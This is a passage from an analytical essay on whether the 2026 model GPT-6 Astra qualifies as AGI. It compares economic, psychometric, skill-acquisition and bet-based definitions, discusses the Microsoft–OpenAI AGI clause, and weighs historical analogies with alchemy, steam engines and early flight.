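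The society also had to decide whether to credit Astra for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came out five days after Astra. A more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra wrote and checked the formal version, which is impressive but is a different achievement from finding the proof.

AGI means one system with many abilities, so a claim to have built it can't rest on the combined results of separate models. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company from earlier sections, has a model that proves theorems, another that translates novels and a third that plans budgets. If it could add their results together, it could claim a general system without having built one. Larkfield could put all three models behind one interface that chose between them automatically. Others could then fairly test the combination as one system, as long as it took every test in that form, including tasks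 that need two of the models at once.

Critics' evidence must also come from the model being judged. Halperin described supervising an AI for three hours before it managed to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but he was using GPT-5.6, so this shows little about Astra. Huxiu mentions a small San Francisco shop whose AI manager fell behind on the rent, granted time off without question and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. The shop must have opened well before Astra's release, so Astra can't have been responsible for most of those losses.

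### Five definitions applied to Astra

Whether Astra is AGI depends on which definition one applies. One of the main definitions, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Another comes from *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, in which Marcus and Brundage set out a bet on ten tasks. The AGI Society also uses these tasks as a test.

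| Definition | What a system has to do | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Performance levels (Google DeepMind) | Reach a given level of skill across a wide range of tasks | Qualifies for the lowest level; higher ones not shown |
| Psychometric (Hendrycks and others) | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition | Needs its own set of tests |
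| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | Learn new skills efficiently | Excellent on one test, which its designers say is not enough |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Do at least eight | No, by Marcus's count |

**Economic value.** OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Read literally, this includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, which Astra can't do. There was little evidence even for office work. TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI left GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks, out of the launch materials. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, but it meant that OpenAI's president announced AGI without a result from the test closest to the company's own definition. When Epoch AI later tried Astra's successor on real work, the model fell short of the group's standard for an employee.

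The definition itself also has a problem. Johnson told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI can also change what counts. If a model translates documents for almost nothing, people will pay much less for translation, and translation will make up a smaller share of all valuable work. A very successful AI could therefore keep missing the threshold because the work it had mastered was no longer worth much.

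**Levels of performance.** In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a scale that separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. At the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI", a system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. At the next, "Competent AGI", it is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. DeepMind rated the leading language models of 2023 as Emerging AGI, so Astra belongs at least at that level. Determining whether it has reached the next would require skilled adults to do a wide range of tasks under the same conditions as Astra. Brockman's claim is therefore true if it refers to Emerging AGI, which models had already reached in 2023, but unproven if it refers to Competent AGI.

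*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and co-authors, divides cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. Each area contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The paper gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, with a particular weakness in long-term memory. The single score is convenient but can mislead. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in storing memories would score 90%, which sounds very close to AGI, even though it could not remember anything new from one day to the next.

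Astra's result would depend partly on what counts as memory. Current models compensate for weak memory by writing notes and reading them later. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system keeps its memories in its network or on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt. This is a fair standard for judging whether Astra can do a job, since many people also rely on notes. But notes contain only what the model selected, and some skills, such as playing the violin, can't be passed on in writing.

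Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, but Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition also takes earlier experience into account. Bach's complaint about training on the whole internet therefore applies here too.

Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage is risking ten dollars for each dollar Marcus risks, which makes sense only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%.

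The ten tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). The video game task looked within reach after ARC-AGI-3. The screenplay task is much harder, and nearly every well-educated adult would fail it.

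The bet is unusually well specified as a forecast, but it has a gap as a test of AGI because its terms refer to "AI systems" that can do eight of the tasks. Under a literal reading, Brundage would win if eight different programs could each do one task, although none of them would be general. A test of whether AGI has arrived would have to require the same system to do all eight.

### Grading the definitions

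Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, suggests that people should stop looking for the one true definition of general AI and ask which definitions are fit to settle a public dispute. Assessors first grade a definition on five criteria of fitness. They then audit who wrote it, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies that verdict, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the definition later.

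To demonstrate the method, Aguilera Briones applied several families of definition to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported only under a definition based on task performance, and not under DeepMind's levels, the psychometric profile or skill acquisition. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The final position was that AGI should not be treated as a yes-or-no question. The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, so the analysis does not assess Astra.

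A claim that a system beats "a well-educated adult" at "many" tasks persuades people because that comparison sounds demanding. But the evidence supports only the "many" part, which is an easy standard, since a system can beat an adult at a thousand tasks and be hopeless at a thousand others.

Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, graded them and ran the demonstration, so other people need to apply the method and see whether their grades agree. Aguilera Briones also notes that the criteria reflect a view of what public decisions require, which others may reject.

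The audit is probably the more useful half, because it relies on facts that people can look up. Applied to September 2026, it finds interests nearly everywhere. Huang sells the chips. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses a definition that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, which is a considerable merit, but it also invites readers to book a session on what AGI means for their plans. Marcus has a reputation as a skeptic to protect. Aguilera Briones accepts that an interested party's definition may still be a good one, so the audit mainly helps to identify who should not be the only judge.

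Aguilera Briones also predicts that better AI will not end the argument by itself, because people who use different definitions value different things. An earlier dispute fits this prediction. In 2023 a Microsoft team tested an early version of GPT-4 on tasks from mathematics, coding, law and other subjects, and declared that it showed "sparks" of AGI, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Aguilera Briones says people largely agreed about what the model did and argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. This slightly oversimplifies the dispute, since outsiders could not repeat the tests on the version Microsoft had used. But they could soon test the public version of GPT-4 as much as they liked, and they still disagreed.

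### When a declaration had legal consequences

For several years, the definition of AGI also affected a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in return for rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit if the declaration came late or never.

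*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of a 2023 agreement that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is much easier to verify than "generally smarter than humans", because accountants can do most of the checking. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Under this definition, a machine that could do everything a person can would not count as AGI if OpenAI gave it away, and a much narrower product, such as a video app, might count if it earned enough.

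In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Requiring a panel was an improvement because it took the decision away from the two companies that would profit from it. However, the companies did not publish a definition for the panel to use, and experts such as Walsh, Bach and Agüera y Arcas would have had trouble agreeing on one.

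Huxiu reported that by the time Astra launched, a fixed term had replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept connected with the company's mission.

The change removed one reason to be suspicious of Brockman's claim, since OpenAI could no longer use it to get out of its obligations to Microsoft. It also ended the formal process for checking such a claim. Under the 2025 agreement, a formal declaration would have gone to people whose job was to check it. Nobody had that duty when Brockman told the press in September 2026 that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI.

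### The case for dropping AGI as a goal

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI very poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Critics had made similar criticisms for years. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how OpenAI and other companies adopted the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their main goal. They are not claiming that AGI is impossible. Their argument is that the goal makes it harder to choose good research, for six reasons:

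- **False agreement.** People who use the same word assume they want the same thing, and so never discuss what they want.
- **Bad science.** Nobody can refute a vague claim, and researchers can easily present a demonstration as though it had tested a hypothesis.
- **Hidden values.** A definition such as OpenAI's looks technical but includes a judgment about what kind of work matters.
- **Poor reasons for choosing goals.** Money, fashion and luck decide what people work on. Many researchers neglected neural networks for decades for reasons that turned out to be mistaken.
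- **Postponed decisions.** Developers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for, and engineers can't test it under normal operating conditions if nobody has said what those are.
- **Exclusion.** The work needs so much computing power that a few companies set the goals, with little input from other disciplines or from the people affected.

They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and give more people a say in choosing them.

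One reply is that the field needs a better definition of AGI, not a different goal. DeepMind's levels, for example, are explicit about what they measure and let people discuss the risks at each level separately. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids their six problems. But they think the word has acquired so many utopian and apocalyptic associations that careful definitions won't prevent hype. The events of September 2026 support this view, since Huang's post used none of the careful definitions that had existed for years.

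Their other answers are weaker. They say a single unifying goal conflicts with pursuing many goals, but a field can do both. In medicine, some researchers study aging in general while others study particular diseases. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". Almost everyone would agree with that, but it is even harder to measure than AGI.

AGI's supporters can also point to its history. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was a "nutcase", and that he and others wanted the field to dream big again. Later large language models are far more general than anything the narrow research of those years produced. This is a good argument for letting some people pursue generality, but a weaker defence of AGI as a target, because the engineers who trained those models were mostly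 working on the much more specific problem of predicting the next word a little better.

Dropping the goal would not stop companies from announcing that they had reached it, but the advice to be specific also applies to announcements. At the same briefing, Brockman said that Astra could fill out forms and navigate web pages, often at superhuman speed. Anyone can check that claim by timing Astra as it fills out a form.

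## The comparisons with alchemy, flight and steam engines

Timing Astra as it fills out a form can show how fast it works, but not whether the research behind it will lead to general intelligence. To judge that, people often turn to history. Skeptics compare AI research with alchemy, whose practitioners spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Supporters compare it with aviation, which succeeded soon after eminent people had called it hopeless, or with the steam engine, which worked for over a century before anyone could explain its limits.

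### What a historical comparison has to show

Anyone arguing from a comparison has to name a feature that the two cases share and explain how it produced the outcome in the old case. The argument still fails if a difference between the cases would stop that feature from having the same effect in the new one.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company from earlier sections, compares itself with the Wright brothers because newspapers ridiculed them both. Ridicule did not help the Wrights fly, so the comparison gives no reason to expect Larkfield to succeed. Larkfield could make a better comparison by pointing out that it tests each component separately, as the Wrights did, because that testing helped them fly. A critic could still reply that a small wing behaves much like a large one, while a component that helps a small AI model may not help a large one.

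Many facts also fit more than one comparison. Early success followed by a long delay describes both alchemy and nineteenth-century aviation. A comparison helps predict the future only if some observation would fit it but not a rival comparison.

### Dreyfus's argument from alchemy

Dreyfus made the comparison with alchemy in 1965. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Alchemists had an impressive early success when they distilled quicksilver (mercury) from what looked like dirt.
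2. They then spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold.
3. They could not succeed, because chemical operations never turn one metal into another. That requires changing the nucleus of the atom.
4. AI researchers also had impressive early successes, and then their progress stalled.
5. They too are working at the wrong level. They try to break intelligent behavior into separate, exactly defined steps, and human intelligence can't be fully analyzed that way.
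6. So more work of the same kind will not produce an intelligent machine.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, for which alchemy provides no evidence. Dreyfus's evidence came from records of people thinking aloud. One chess player began by noticing that his opponent's rook was undefended. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus argued that the player therefore couldn't have found the rook by checking the pieces one by one, and that cues from the whole board must have drawn his attention to it. In another record, a person solving a logic problem went back and corrected an earlier step. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in their General Problem Solver corresponded to this.

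Papert replied that people's impressions of how their minds work don't reveal how a machine must work to get the same result. He also complained that Dreyfus ignored differences in computing capacity, since a computer with a million times the capacity of those of the 1960s might manage a task that they couldn't.

Papert's second point provides a way to test the comparison. More computing power will help if that is all researchers lack, but not if they are working at the wrong level, just as a bigger furnace would not have helped the alchemists. It did help in chess. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second and won mainly by counting out moves, the method Dreyfus thought inadequate, so his comparison fails there. It holds up better for translation, where researchers succeeded only after they replaced hand-written rules with networks that learn from examples.

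Dreyfus was less certain about this in some passages. He asked whether fast computers could "bludgeon through" where people use more elegant techniques, and answered that only experiments could determine how far they could get this way. He suspected that the limit was near, which is a much weaker claim than saying that digital computers can't do the job.

### What Dreyfus did not claim

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* compares AI researchers to alchemists, meaning skilled people who sincerely pursue a goal by a method that can't reach it. The comparison doesn't accuse the field of fraud, though Dreyfus separately accused some researchers of encouraging exaggerated stories about chess programs.

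He asked whether all the work and money had been wasted and answered, "Not at all." He thought the failures were the best evidence yet against the old philosophical idea that all thinking consists of discrete steps. He also expected computers to be useful alongside people. He wrote that a chess player who could call on a machine to count out moves would be "a formidable opponent". Garry Kasparov played such a match in 1998, with both players using computers.

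Dreyfus also did not say that the goal was impossible. He pointed out that people eventually got gold from lead, once they worked on the nucleus. Physicists at CERN have since measured this in their particle collider, which made about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold from lead between 2015 and 2018. Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and he thought an entirely different sort of machine might one day do what the brain does.

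### The climber and the continuum

Dreyfus's other famous comparison was a reply to Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal" in their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. Climbing a 20-meter tree brings him closer by about 0.000005% of the distance, but climbing taller trees will never get him there. Dreyfus called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives a later version by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, in which the climber is a monkey.

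Feigenbaum and Feldman had also written that existing programs were at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, and that nobody had offered evidence or proof of an insurmountable hurdle farther along it. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as an alchemist's manifesto. In his version, alchemists have so far managed only low-level transformations of metals, but nobody has proved that they will never find the philosopher's stone, which can turn any element into any other.

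The parody is effective because the alchemists could have used this argument forever. A lack of proof that something is impossible is not a reason to expect it. But the parody doesn't show that AI faces a hurdle, either. Feigenbaum and Feldman's point was a fair reply to someone who says that machine intelligence is impossible.

An alternative to the tree comparison is a staircase, on which each step supports the next. The staircase is the better comparison if later successes were built on earlier ones. Mitchell lists several systems announced as steps toward something more general, including Deep Blue and OpenAI's GPT-3. In hindsight, Deep Blue looks like a tree, since its special chess chips contributed almost nothing to today's general systems. GPT-3 looks more like a step on a staircase, because OpenAI kept extending the same approach and its models now do research mathematics.

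Mitchell was still right to object to both announcements, because an impressive result alone did not justify either one. Language models could also keep improving without leading to general intelligence. That would be the natural conclusion if they got better at mathematics and software for years but not at work that calls for judgment.

### What alchemists actually did

In 1977 Terry Winograd, who had written SHRDLU, the program that discussed blocks, also compared AI to alchemy. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he likened AI researchers to people pouring substances together to see what happens, without a satisfactory theory. But he added that the alchemists' curiosity and practical experience had provided the data from which others developed chemistry. He therefore saw the comparison as a reason to carry on collecting results, whereas Dreyfus had seen it as a reason to stop and think again.

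Historians have found much evidence to support Winograd's view. William Newman and Lawrence Principe studied the laboratory notebooks of George Starkey, a seventeenth-century alchemist who taught Robert Boyle chemistry. Starkey planned his experiments, recorded his failures and changed his ideas in response.

Principe, who is also a chemist, has repeated some of the old recipes. One, in a book of 1604, describes how to make a yellow glass from antimony ore. It failed when Principe used pure modern materials. The recipe called for Hungarian ore, so he tried ore from eastern Europe, and it worked. He found that this ore contained a little silica, and the pure material also worked when he added silica to it. The alchemist had reported a real result without knowing its cause, which Principe found almost four centuries later.

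But alchemists also hid their methods. They left out steps, scattered a recipe across several books and used cover names, such as "Diana's doves" for silver. Chemists could learn from this work only if they decoded it. Winograd's comparison therefore depends on researchers sharing their data in a form others can use, which AI companies often don't do.

Many alchemists had a theory, though people often imagine they had only tricks. They believed that all metals consisted of two principles, which they called mercury and sulfur, in different proportions and degrees of purity. On that theory, it was sensible to try to make gold by adjusting the mixture. The theory was wrong, which suits Dreyfus's comparison, because he accused AI researchers of relying on a false assumption. Alchemy fits less well with the best-known modern version of the comparison, which is about methods that have no good explanation.

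### Rahimi's complaint

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google said in a speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He and Ben Recht of Berkeley had won an award there for an older paper. Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by alchemy they meant a way of working that produces practical results without much understanding of why, and that they did not intend the word as an insult.

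Several of their examples concerned gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. It repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in whatever direction reduces the error. In one case, training failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague later found the reason. Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, has a setting β₂ that is usually 0.999, and at step *t* it divides by

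1 − β₂ᵗ.

The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, which made Adam divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht acknowledged that this was a software bug rather than a mystery about the algorithm. Two other cases were more troubling because changing the order in which the computer added numbers could lead gradient descent to a very different solution. The order makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it slightly changes the rounding, and training can magnify that change.

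Another example was batch normalization, which rescales the signals passing between the layers of a network. Rahimi and Recht admired it because it "works amazingly well in practice", but said that nobody understood it.

Their remedies were mostly experiments. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed testing the parts of an algorithm separately, running ablations, and performing basic sanity tests on the results. MindBlog (2018) also mentions "sliced analysis", which means checking whether an improvement in one area makes another worse. Suppose 80% of a test's questions are common and 20% are rare. A new version of a model raises the score on the common questions from 90% to 94% but lowers it on the rare ones from 40% to 34%. The overall score rises from 80% to 82%, so someone who saw only that figure would not know the model had become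 worse at the rare questions.

A simple experiment soon showed that the original explanation of batch normalization was probably wrong. The technique's inventors had said that it worked by keeping the distribution of the signals steady during training. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added random noise to the signals after batch normalization had rescaled them. This made the distribution unsteady again, but the networks still trained about as well. The researchers proposed that batch normalization instead makes the error change more smoothly as the connections change, so that each adjustment is more reliable.

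### LeCun's reply

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. For example, the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He likened criticizing today's engineers for lacking a theory to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out its theoretical limits.

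LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. Machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, he wrote, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a good solution. They preferred methods with better mathematical guarantees, even though neural networks often worked well. He compared this to looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

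This is a strong argument against insisting on theory first, but Rahimi had not done so. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said the problem was teaching, not theory. LeCun had learned what works by running more experiments than almost anyone, while newcomers saw only whole models, which looked like magic to them. Rahimi wanted people with LeCun's skill to share simple experiments and simple theorems that others could learn from. He agreed that alchemical approaches were important because they speed up the work.

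Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) partly agrees with LeCun but defends searching under the streetlight. Someone who wants to understand the whole area can sensibly start with the part that is easiest to see and work outward, although someone who only wants the keys should look where they fell. Researchers may learn something about large networks from a small one they can fully analyze, even if it is useless as a product.

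LeCun's history is less reliable than his argument. Johannes Kepler published an explanation of how the telescope worked in 1611, only three years after it appeared. Sometimes theory came first. James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied that radio waves existed more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them, and Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) gives the example of satellite navigation, which would drift by about seven miles a day without corrections based on Einstein's theory of relativity. The same article supports LeCun's account of steam engines, which suggests that either theory or invention can come first.

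### How steam engineers made progress

The steam engine is LeCun's best example. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, Carnot published his analysis in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics took their modern form only around 1850. But engineers did a lot of careful testing in the meantime.

John Smeaton surveyed the engines in use around Newcastle, built a small experimental engine and ran more than a hundred tests on it, changing one thing at a time. In the early 1770s he built a full-sized engine that got about two-thirds more work from a bushel of coal than the average engine in his survey. Walter Vincenti, a historian of engineering, calls this method parameter variation and points out that it can succeed without any theory of why one design is better. Watt also made measurements. When he repaired a model of Newcomen's engine, he found that it wasted most of its steam reheating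 a cylinder it had just cooled. He solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel.

Openness mattered too. Watt's patent expired in 1800, and from 1811 the mine engineers of Cornwall published monthly reports of how much work each engine did per bushel of coal and details of its design. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari found that the engineers made rapid progress by copying and improving each other's engines. By the 1840s the average engine in the reports had become about three times as efficient, although there was still no finished theory of heat.

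This history partly supports both men. LeCun is right that engineers didn't have to wait for a theory. But Smeaton and the Cornish engineers worked much as Rahimi wanted, running controlled tests that others could learn from. They differed from the alchemists more in how openly they measured and reported than in how much theory they had.

When the theory did arrive, it told engineers something that no list of results could. Carnot's reasoning leads to an upper limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

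1 − *T*c/*T*h,

where *T*h is the temperature of the steam and *T*c that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 16%. Raising the steam to 200°C raises the limit to about 34%. An engineer who knew this would stop looking for a 20% engine at the lower temperature and start building stronger boilers.

### Whether theory is catching up

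If AI is like the steam engine, researchers should eventually be able to explain why their methods work. If it is like alchemy in Rahimi's sense, they will keep finding methods that work without being able to predict what a change will do. The most useful evidence for which comparison fits is therefore how well researchers can predict the effect of a change.

They have become better at this in some respects. In 2018 François Chollet complained that researchers used "folklore and magic spells" to choose learning rates, which control how much a network changes after each mistake. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues published a theory of how such settings should change as a network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million adjustable numbers and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion, which then outperformed the published version of that model. The tuning took 7% as much computing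 as training the large model. In this case a theory replaced folklore, although it covers only some of the choices that developers have to make.

Researchers in a field called interpretability have also started to discover what trained networks do internally. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It had learned to convert the numbers into waves and combine them with trigonometric formulas. The researchers checked this by removing parts of the network and confirming that its performance changed as expected.

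Large models are much harder to explain. In 2025 Anthropic traced how its Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing gave a more accurate account than the model did, but the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

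Nobody can yet explain some surprising results. In ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra did worse on ARC-AGI-3 with a little reasoning than with none, although still more reasoning helped. No general theory would have predicted this. There is also no accepted equivalent of Carnot's limit for AI, which would be a ceiling on how capable any system could become with a given amount of data and computing. Scaling laws are closer to the Cornish engineers' reports because they describe measured performance.

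So far, AI resembles the steam engine before Carnot more than it resembles alchemy, because its engineers keep improving machines whose results others can measure. LeCun's comparison also implies that a theory will come. There is still little evidence for that, but only 14 years have passed since deep learning took off, compared with 112 between Newcomen and Carnot, so it is too early to say he is wrong on this point.

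### What the Wright brothers knew and tested

AI's supporters like the comparison with flight best. Papert used it to argue that specialized problems are a sign of maturity. His examples were supersonic airliners and atomic aircraft, and he wrote that their engineers could no more build an airplane than fly themselves.

The atomic aircraft was an unfortunate example. The United States had already canceled its program in 1961, after spending about a billion dollars, and no airplane has flown on nuclear power. The program's engineers solved some of their many specialized problems, but that didn't mean they were close to a useful machine. The supersonic airliner did fly, a year after Papert wrote. Specialization is consistent with both success and failure, so an observer can't use it to predict which will happen.

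LeCun's claim that the airplane came before aerodynamics is only partly true. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, writes that people had long known the basic aerodynamics needed for an airplane, namely the lift and drag on a surface in a steady stream of air. Inventors also had light engines and suitable methods of construction, but they lacked a way to control the machine in the air. Most of them tried to build aircraft so stable that the pilot would have little to do. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal steered by swinging his body, and died in 1896 when this did not give him enough control. The Wrights concentrated on control from the start, and in 1899 they tested their ideas on a kite with a five-foot wingspan.

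They also checked Lilienthal's data. In the autumn of 1901 they mounted a curved surface and a flat one on a bicycle wheel so that the wind pushed them in opposite directions. Lilienthal's table implied that the two would balance with the curved surface at 5°. They actually balanced at 18°, as Wilbur told the engineer Octave Chanute in a letter of October 6 (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1901).

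The brothers did not stop at this result. They built a wind tunnel and, according to Centennial of Flight's *The impact of the tunnel*, ran repeatable tests on more than 200 surfaces. NASA explains that they compared pairs of models that differed in one respect, to measure the effect of that single change. The better measurements persuaded Wilbur that Lilienthal's table was much closer to the truth than he had thought. Much of the lift missing from the brothers' gliders was due to an older error, in a constant usually credited to Smeaton. Engineers calculated lift with the formula

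lift = *k* × area × speed² × lift coefficient,

and used 0.005 for *k*. The Wrights found that it was about 0.0033, so the old value made every wing seem about 50% better than it was.

The Wrights therefore did far more testing than the phrase "practice before theory" suggests, but they did succeed without one important part of the theory. Culick notes that they never wrote down equations for how an aircraft rotates, so they could not fully understand its stability. He thinks this was probably why they mistakenly put the horizontal control surface in front of the wings, which made their airplane hard to fly.

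Samuel Langley's failure to build a working piloted aircraft is a warning against relying on size alone. Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution and a rival of the Wright brothers, flew a steam-powered model without a pilot in 1896. He then enlarged the design to carry a person and gave it an engine of about 50 horsepower, four times as powerful as the Wrights'. It crashed on both attempts in late 1903, the second nine days before the Wrights flew. Enlarging AI models has worked much better, since larger ones have kept improving at many tasks. But a skeptic could fairly ask whether AI also lacks something essential, as early aviation lacked control. A weakness that stayed the same while models grew and improved at everything else would be evidence that it does.

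### Airplanes and birds

Supporters of AI often argue that a machine can be intelligent without working like a brain, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings. This is a good reply to Dreyfus's argument from chess players' thoughts, and Papert gave essentially the same one. The history of flight mostly supports it. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley realized that an aircraft could produce lift and thrust with separate parts, whereas a bird's wings produce both. After that, inventors could work on fixed wings instead of imitating birds.

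Early aviation engineers did study birds. Lilienthal called his book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*, and Wilbur Wright got the idea of twisting the wings to control rolling from watching birds. The engineers copied what was useful and left out the flapping. Similarly, the inventors of neural networks borrowed the idea of many connected units from the brain but left out most of the biology.

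Birds also proved that heavy things could fly, just as people prove that general intelligence is physically possible. Alchemists had no such proof, because nobody had reliably seen lead turn into gold. This is the best reason to compare AGI to flight rather than alchemy. But birds had been flying throughout human history, so their example didn't help predict when people would fly.

The comparison with flight is weakest on what would count as success. Orville Wright later explained that he counted the brothers' flight of December 17, 1903, as the first because the machine had carried a man, taken off under its own power, flown forward without losing speed and landed at a point as high as its starting point. A witness could check each of these without knowing how wings work. AGI has no agreed criteria of that kind, so people could still disagree about whether a machine had succeeded, even if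 it differed from a brain as much as an airplane differs from a bird.

### The experts who said no

Experts dismissed flight shortly before it happened. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin said that he had no faith in any kind of flight except ballooning. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested that flight might be a problem people could never solve. After Langley's first crash that month, 69 days before the Wrights flew, *The New York Times* guessed that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

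People retell these stories to suggest that today's skeptics about AGI will look equally foolish, but the stories are a biased sample. A mistaken dismissal makes a much better story than a correct one, so hardly anybody remembers, for example, the experts who rightly dismissed perpetual motion machines.

Suppose inventors propose 100 machines, and ten of them will work within a decade. Experts dismiss five of those ten and 80 of the other 90. A dismissed machine then has a 5/85 chance of working, or about 6%, compared with 10% for all the machines. The experts' dismissal is evidence against a machine, even though they were wrong about half of the ones that worked and later writers can quote those five mistakes.

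An expert's knowledge of the specific work also matters. Kelvin and Newcomb were distinguished scientists, but neither was building aircraft. By the end of 1902, the Wrights had a glider they could steer and mainly needed an engine and propellers. Someone who had seen that glider fly would have had much better evidence than anyone who relied on Newcomb's reputation. But even close knowledge of the work was not always enough. Wilbur later admitted that in 1901, after a disappointing season with their second glider, he had told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years.
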